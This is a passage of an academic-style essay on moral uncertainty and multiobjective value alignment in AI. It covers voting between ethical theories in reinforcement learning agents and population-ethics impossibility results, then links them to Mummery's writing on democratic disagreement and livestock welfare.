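EC(a) = Σ P(T) × C(a, T)

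Here P(T) is the agent's credence in theory T, and C(a, T) is the choiceworthiness of action a according to T.

MacAskill and his coauthors object to the obvious alternative, following whichever theory seems most probable, because the result depends on how finely one divides theories. Someone with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If she divided utilitarianism into two slightly different versions with 30 per cent each, she would follow the rival instead. They also imagine a doctor who thinks there is an even chance that the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. One drug is permissible if chimpanzee welfare does not matter and extremely wrong if it does, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third drug seems the sensible choice, although the doctor is certain that it is wrong.

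Their positive argument is that we should treat doubt about morality like any other doubt. A person who doesn't know the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth. Someone may also avoid eating chicken without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding.

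The trouble is that the rule adds scores from different theories, so it needs them to share a scale. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who may donate to a malaria charity or help close relatives. On an impartial theory, in which the winner has a credence of 0.4, the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. On a theory of special obligations, with a credence of 0.6, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. Then

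EC(charity) = 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424

EC(family) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40

Dividing the impartial theory's scores by 100 gives 10 and 0.1, which represent the same theory because only the ratios between differences are meaningful. The totals become 28 for the charity and 36.04 for the family, so the choice reverses. Adding scores across theories therefore has the same fault that the 2018 paper identifies in adding scores across objectives.

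With the original numbers, the winner would still have to give to the charity if her credence in the impartial theory fell to 2 per cent. Makins calls this "swamping" and points out that it happens because the rule takes account of how much is at stake, which is a feature people like. His remedy is to ask how much the agent would want each option supposing a given theory were true, which puts every score on one person's scale of desire. This suits a lottery winner better than a robot, which would have to rely on a person's desires.

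### Voting between theories

MacAskill and his coauthors propose a different remedy, variance voting, for theories that share no scale. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options, so that no theory gains influence from its choice of units. If the lottery winner applies this to her two options alone, both theories have equal gaps and the more probable one wins. The family gets the money under either set of numbers, but the method discards the impartial theory's judgement that the charity is *much* better.

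Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built agents that vote in this way. They cite the 2018 paper among attempts to give machines an ethical theory, and observe that multiobjective learning can find the efficient trade-offs without saying which one to use. Their experiments put an agent in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit some people unless the agent harms others to prevent it. In the "double" version it has three options:

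| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man into the trolley's path | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, and let it hit X people | −X | 0 |

They first tried Nash voting, in which each theory has a sub-agent with a budget of votes and the robot takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total. In a single dilemma, each sub-agent learned to use its whole budget on its favourite action. The theory with more credence therefore always won, and the robot almost never diverted the trolley, although that is the natural compromise. In a simpler dilemma with one person on the side track, the number of people on the main track did not affect the robot's choice. It had some effect when a second dilemma with unknown stakes followed, because the sub-agents then had a reason to save votes.

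Variance voting did better on both counts. Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations the agent can face, so a theory has more influence in situations where the stakes are higher than usual by its standards. The agent diverted the trolley when its credences in the two theories were fairly close.

When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, the variance-voting agent never pressed it, but in many situations it stopped saving the people on the main track. A one-step example has ten people on the main track, one on the side track and 70 per cent credence in utilitarianism. Without the button, the normalised gap between diverting the trolley and doing nothing is the same size for both theories, so the agent follows the one with more credence and diverts. The button raises the utilitarian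 variance so much that the utilitarian gap shrinks to 0.06, against 0.22 for deontology. Weighted by credence, that is 0.05 against 0.07, so the agent does nothing. Deleting the button would help here, but they see no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases. The button did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman relate the trade-off to Arrow's theorem, by which any deterministic voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter dictate the outcome.

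Within any one set of options, variance voting is a weighted sum, with weights equal to credence divided by standard deviation. It selects the compromise in the double trolley problem because that option lies above the line between the two extremes. It would never select an option that lies below such a line, such as the robot's a5. This may not bother someone who is unsure which of two theories is right and is only hedging against error, but a pluralist who believes that both values are real has more reason to object.

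Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that methods which avoid comparing theories can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose an agent finds three theories equally credible and faces three choices between *a* and *b*. In each choice, two theories favour *a* by one unit and the other favours *b* by ten, with a different theory in the minority each time. If the agent normalises each choice separately, it picks *a* every time. It then gains two units and loses ten on each theory, so all three rank the result below always picking *b*. Ecoffet and Lehman's averaging avoids this problem because it gives the three theories the same fixed weights throughout.

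### Rankings that cannot exist

All these methods look for a better way to rank options. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that in some areas no acceptable complete ranking exists. His evidence comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One of the theorems he takes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius runs roughly as follows:

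1. Start with a very happy, perfectly equal population. Make everyone in it a little happier and add some people whose lives are barely worth living. This does not make things worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, it is at least as good to give everyone the same welfare, at a level just above that of the added people.
3. Raise everyone's welfare slightly, so that their lives are still barely worth living. This is an improvement.
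4. The result must be better than the population at the start. Yet it seems that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, and the argument could have started with that one.

Each step is hard to reject, but together they form a cycle. Separating the objectives does not resolve this, because the selection rule in MOMEU ranks every pair of vectors and so must violate at least one of the principles, however many entries the vectors have.

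Eckersley would leave some comparisons open by giving an agent a partial ordering, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it. Alternatively, the agent could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the n principles in a circle, so the probabilities of breaking each principle add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken, which is 25 per cent for the four-step circle. The partial ordering suits a pluralist who thinks that some values are incomparable, while someone who believes in a correct ranking but does not know what it is could use the probabilities.

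An agent that leaves some comparisons open must still act. Eckersley suggests that it might ask a person, look for a clearly better option or choose at random, though he admits that none of these is ideal. He also considers accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, but thinks it irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so much. The theorems are more relevant to a system that allocates medical resources, which may affect how many people are born and how long they live, than to a robot that hands out tablets, which hardly affects either. Eckersley conjectures that similar results hold for goods such as freedom and knowledge.

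### Machines with several stakeholders

Later multiobjective research has mostly concerned people who want different things, rather than doubt about moral theories. An early system, MORAL (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), learns from several experts by inferring a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. One person then chooses the better behaviour from each of a series of pairs, and the system uses these choices to set the weights in a weighted sum of these functions.

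Peschl and his coauthors tested MORAL with simulated experts in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent had 75 steps in which to rescue six people and fight a fire, and the simulated judge ranked any extra rescue above any amount of firefighting. After 25 questions, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for firefighting. A method that learns a single reward from comparisons saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3, even after 1,000 questions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only MORAL had the demonstrations and the ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

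In the second world, the agent delivered packages among dirty tiles, fragile vases and people who needed help. One expert helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. A hostile judge kept preferring behaviour that broke more vases, yet the agent trained on the two experts' rewards broke fewer as training went on. Changing the weights could only move the agent's behaviour towards one expert or the other, and neither of them broke vases. The same mechanism would preserve a prejudice that all the experts shared. Although MORAL learns from many people, a single judge decides the final trade-off when they conflict.

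Vamplew and colleagues propose going further. Their simplest design treats each stakeholder as one objective and balances the objectives with a rule such as generalised Gini. In a fuller design, the objectives are values, each stakeholder has a personal utility function over those values, and the Gini rule combines the resulting utilities. This separates conflicts within a person, such as a patient torn between safety and independence, from conflicts between people, such as two patients who disagree about safety. They knew of no existing agent that did all this. Most multiobjective algorithms are efficient only with two to four objectives, but one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic values and a hospital has hundreds of stakeholders.

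People also change their minds. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents across many credences so that a designer could later revise the credences without retraining. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose something similar for individual users. An agent learns a set of policies in advance, starts with a default, monitors the user's face or tone of voice, and switches policy if the user seems displeased. It stores a profile for each person. The paper reports no experiments, and Harland and her coauthors acknowledge that such an agent learns of a mistake only after making it. They suggest that it should explain itself and make amends. A frown is also ambiguous, since a patient may dislike the robot's decision or just the taste of the tablets. Stored profiles work for people who use the robot one after another, but if two patients call for it at the same moment,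 it still needs a rule for choosing between them.

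## Mummery's own writing on disagreement and contested values

Mummery has written for years about choices like the one between two patients who call at the same moment, where answering one leaves the other waiting. These writings belong to continental philosophy and political theory, and they don't discuss robots or use the vocabulary of utilities. The 2018 paper doesn't cite any of them, or Jacques Derrida and Chantal Mouffe, who are important to her work. There is no proof that her other writing influenced the proposal, and any similarity may be a coincidence.

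### Answering one person and failing another

Philosophers have often looked for a fixed foundation for ethics, such as God's will or human nature. "Post-metaphysical" thinkers have given up the search, and in *The Post to Come* (2005) Mummery answers critics who say this leaves them with no ethics at all. She starts from Martin Heidegger and works through later movements, including phenomenology, deconstruction and pragmatism. She concedes that some reach an impasse, but argues that others provide the outline of an ethics that does not collapse into paradox.

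Mummery's *Proper Responses* has a narrower subject, Derrida's book *Specters of Marx*. Derrida called his way of reading deconstruction. It looks for what a text depends on but its author tries to exclude. Mummery's own thesis is that Derrida's book on Marx is also a reply to the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, whom Derrida barely mentions in it. Most of the moral claims in the essay are Derrida's or Levinas's, and she reports them with evident sympathy.

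Levinas held that a person who faces one other human being has an unlimited obligation to them. A third person changes this, because the two claims have to be compared, and this comparison gives rise to justice, courts, schools and committees. The third person need not be in the room. A nurse sitting with a frightened patient may feel that she owes him all the time he needs, but other patients on the ward also have claims on her time.

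Derrida's view is harsher than Levinas's. Being faithful to one person means failing others, so the choice is always "between betrayal and betrayal", and nobody can say with a good conscience that she chose well. In Mummery's account, Levinas puts the obligation to one person first and justice then regulates the competing claims, while Derrida thinks the other claims unsettle that first relation from the beginning, so any attempt at justice involves some injustice. Levinas looked forward to a final peace, whereas Derrida, on a reading that Mummery takes partly from Martin Hägglund, hoped at best for a "lesser violence".

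Derrida calls this predicament "undecidability", meaning that no rule can guarantee that a decision is just. The term does not imply that people are unable to decide, or that the reasons on each side are equally strong. If the nurse followed no rule, she is not entitled to call her decision just. If she did follow one, nothing guarantees the rule. If something did guarantee it, she would only have calculated the answer, which Derrida does not count as a just decision either.

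The last step is the least convincing. A nurse who applies a sound rule to an easy case seems to act justly, and it would be odd to deny this just because the case was easy. "Betrayal" is also a strong word for leaving a patient to wait for a blanket while the nurse resuscitates someone else. Derrida is more persuasive about hard cases, where he comes close to the pluralists' point about regret, though unlike them he denies that anyone can be sure a choice was right.

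Mummery writes that we must still calculate, and "calculate better", in a passage where her voice and Derrida's are hard to tell apart. Justice requires us to respect each person as unlike any other, and also to count people and treat them equally. No procedure fully does both, so Derrida describes justice as always "to come", meaning that we can never say any arrangement, present or future, has completed it. Marx, by contrast, expected communism to fulfil the promise.

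Some Marxists found this evasive. Mummery quotes Terry Eagleton's complaint that Derrida wanted to use Marxism as a means of criticism but was far less willing to engage with its positive content. An engineer could make a similar complaint, since the essay offers no selection rule. A vector would not capture Levinas's idea either, because no finite score expresses an unlimited obligation, and an infinite score would bring back the problem with the infinite penalty for lying. An engineer could still take from the essay a reason to be modest about any rule, since a robot can follow its rule perfectly and still fail someone who had a real claim on it.

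### Argument without agreement

Derrida also wrote of a "democracy to come", and Mummery took up the phrase in *Rorty, Derrida, and the role of faith in democracy to come* (2007), an article on him and the American pragmatist Richard Rorty. In more concrete studies, she and the media scholar Debbie Rodan ask whether ordinary people do anything useful by arguing in public when they mostly fail to persuade each other.

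The first study, Mummery and Rodan's *Chewing the Communal Cud* (2011), compared recent debates in broadsheet newspapers' letters to the editor and on political blogs with the conditions that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set for rational deliberation, in which participants try to reach agreement through reasons alone. Letters pages are an unlikely place for such deliberation, since they have commercial owners and editors who decide what to print, but Mummery and Rodan argue that communities do deliberate in these forums and can do so productively without aiming strictly at consensus. The chapter appeared in a volume on technologies for collaborative decision-making, so Mummery was writing about disagreement for a technical readership seven years before the AI paper.

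In *The role of blogging in public deliberation and democracy*, Mummery and Rodan (2013) examined three Australian blogs: the multi-author Larvatus Prodeo and the individual blogs of conservative commentator Andrew Bolt and former Australian Democrats senator Andrew Bartlett. Participants debated matters of public concern without evidently reaching rational agreement. Mummery and Rodan object to fixing the endpoint of deliberation in advance, and conclude that deliberation can be worthwhile even if it has no tangible outcome, or only a partial one that people may later revise.

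Three blogs are enough to show that such exchanges happen, though not how common they are or whether they improve anyone's decisions. People in a blog thread can also leave a question open for years because, unlike a parliament or a hospital, they don't have to act on it.

Mummery (2017), in *Radicalizing Democracy for the Twenty-first century*, discusses radical democracy, a family of theories that treat continuing disagreement as a proper part of democracy. In the best-known version, Mouffe and Ernesto Laclau argue that power and exclusion are present in all social relations, including those based on consensus. If they are right, a settlement that everyone seems to accept deserves suspicion, because it may only have silenced the people who lost. Radical democrats would keep elections and parliaments, but they also value protest and social movements.

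The book is largely an introduction to other people's theories, and its reviewers recommend it to students as an overview, so not every position in it is necessarily Mummery's own. It still has a fairly clear direction, moving from the question of who and where the radical democrat is to democracy across national borders, and ending with a chapter on how democracy might include the natural world. Animals are a difficult case for anyone who wants to settle values by public argument, because they cannot take part in it.

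### Livestock and the balance of interests

In *Making Change*, Mummery, Rodan and Nolton describe the welfare of Australian livestock as a contested issue with animal-protectionist, liberationist, economic, agricultural, cultural and legal standpoints. Each state and territory strikes its own balance between them. Mummery and her co-authors have no doubt that the farming industry does best from current practice, which gives most weight to the industry's Model Codes of Practice. The codes set minimum rather than best standards, and are neither compulsory nor enforceable in practice.

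The courts offer little help. Livestock are legally property, so a person has to bring any case on their behalf, and that person usually needs a "special interest" in it. In an influential 1980 ruling, an Australian court held that intellectual or emotional concern does not qualify. Applicants must stand to gain or lose something beyond the satisfaction of righting a wrong. Farmers can therefore qualify easily when their income is at risk, but being appalled by a battery cage is not enough.

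Mummery and colleagues point out that laws tend to follow community attitudes, so campaigners have turned to the public. Animals Australia launched its "Make it Possible" campaign in October 2012 with a video on prime-time television and YouTube. The message was that factory farming causes unnecessary suffering and that everyone can and should help to end it. Visitors to the website could pledge to refuse factory-farmed products, eat fewer animal products, give up meat or donate money. Another group, Voiceless, concentrated on lawyers, government and grants. An app called Animal Effect sent subscribers notices of rallies and other events, but its makers shelved it in 2015 because money was short and the advocacy groups were competing with one another.

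In this dispute, Mummery and her co-authors want the law to change, and they study campaigns partly to find out what works. But they also look for common ground, and they find it in a belief almost every Australian shares, that nobody should intentionally inflict unnecessary pain on animals. In one Queensland survey, only 14 per cent of respondents were unwilling to pay more for ethically produced animal products. The authors warn that shocking images can put people off, especially when used to condemn what those people eat, and that reform will fail if the public believes it harms human interests.

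This common ground is narrower than it looks, because the two sides disagree about what counts as "unnecessary". A farmer can accept the principle and say that crowded sheds are necessary to produce cheap eggs. The principle still gives them something to argue about, since the farmer now has to explain why the crowding is needed.

The evidence that the campaign changed minds is suggestive at best. In March 2013, 88 per cent of 780 comments under the video were supportive, but people who comment on a campaign video don't represent the public. In *Becoming activist*, Mummery and Rodan (2019) say that the campaign reached nearly 12 million viewers and affected the reported behaviour and self-understanding of more than 291,000 Australians. That second figure is only slightly higher than the number of pledges on the website in May 2016 (283,845), and it is easier to make a pledge than to change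 one's diet.

Public argument also has imbalances of power. In May 2013 the supermarket chain Coles agreed to sell shopping bags that supported the campaign. Coles reported that about 70 per cent of the first emails it received were positive, but beef and lamb producers threatened to stop supplying it. Animals Australia then publicly released Coles from the arrangement, though the publicity brought in enough donations to put the advertisements back on television.

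### Who chooses the objectives

Mummery's political writing and the 2018 paper both keep a conflict visible after someone has settled it. The paper represents the conflict as separate scores in a vector, and her political writing allows the losing side to keep voicing its disagreement. Both also allow people to revise the settlement. If the adjustable thresholds of Vamplew and colleagues came with a review date, they would be much like the partial, revisable outcomes that Mummery and Rodan defend.

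The 2018 paper and Mummery's political writing differ over who does the revising. In the 2018 paper, system designers choose the objectives and the selection rule. Even its trimmed average combines only the views of several designers, not those of the wider public. Mummery's political writing leaves questions of this kind to continuing argument among citizens, including those who weren't invited to take part. MOMEU allows designers to consult citizens first but doesn't require it, and a vector produced without consultation looks just as complete as one produced with it.

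Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, takes a position between the two. He separates the technical question of how to encode values in a machine from the normative question of which values to encode. To answer the normative question, he looks for principles that treat people fairly and have widespread support. This requires more of a designer than the 2018 paper does. A radical democrat would accept the aim of fairness but be warier of using widespread support as a test, because people who have never seen inside a shed might support the Model Codes.

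Public argument about such matters can continue while a machine acts, because people do not have to argue about each decision. A hospital could publish the robot's objectives and thresholds, let it act on them for a year, and then hear from patients, families and staff before setting them again. The robot would always have a rule to follow, which addresses the strongest objection to relying on public argument, that a machine cannot wait for the argument to end.

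The livestock codes show how such an arrangement can fail. They can also be revised, but government bodies for primary industries commission and endorse them, and revision does little for those who have no say in it.

Livestock also raise the question of who gets an objective at all, which comes before any choice of selection rule. Suppose a farm uses an AI system to decide how many chickens to keep in a shed. The scores in this example are invented.

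| Birds in the shed | Profit | Welfare of the birds |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 15,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the designer lists only profit, the system chooses 20,000 birds under any sensible rule. Adding welfare as an objective changes nothing if the designer takes the welfare threshold from an industry code that sets it at only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the system chooses 15,000. A code of practice is an alignment framework in the 2018 paper's sense, so the system that follows the industry code and chooses 20,000 birds is properly aligned with the framework it was given. A vector exposes conflicts among the listed objectives, but the campaigners complained that something was missing from the list, or was included only at a level the industry could already meet.

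Giving each bird its own entry would have the opposite effect. Under Bentham's sum, the farmer's profit would count for little against thousands of scores for chickens. Under maximin, the system would prioritise whichever individual was worst off, which in a crowded shed is probably a bird. Few farmers would install such a system. Whether the birds are counted individually, as a group, or not at all therefore affects the outcome more than the choice between a sum and maximin, and the mathematics of MOMEU does not specify how to count them.

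Public argument does not automatically answer the question either. Chickens cannot argue for themselves, and most people buy eggs. Mummery's work on the campaigns suggests that animals' interests are heard only when human advocates insist on it, often against the wishes of those who profit from the existing balance. A yearly review of a farm system's objectives would therefore have to admit people with no financial stake in the farm. If it heard only from people with the kind of "special interest" the court required in 1980, nobody could ask for a new objective, though the farmer could still ask for a lower threshold.
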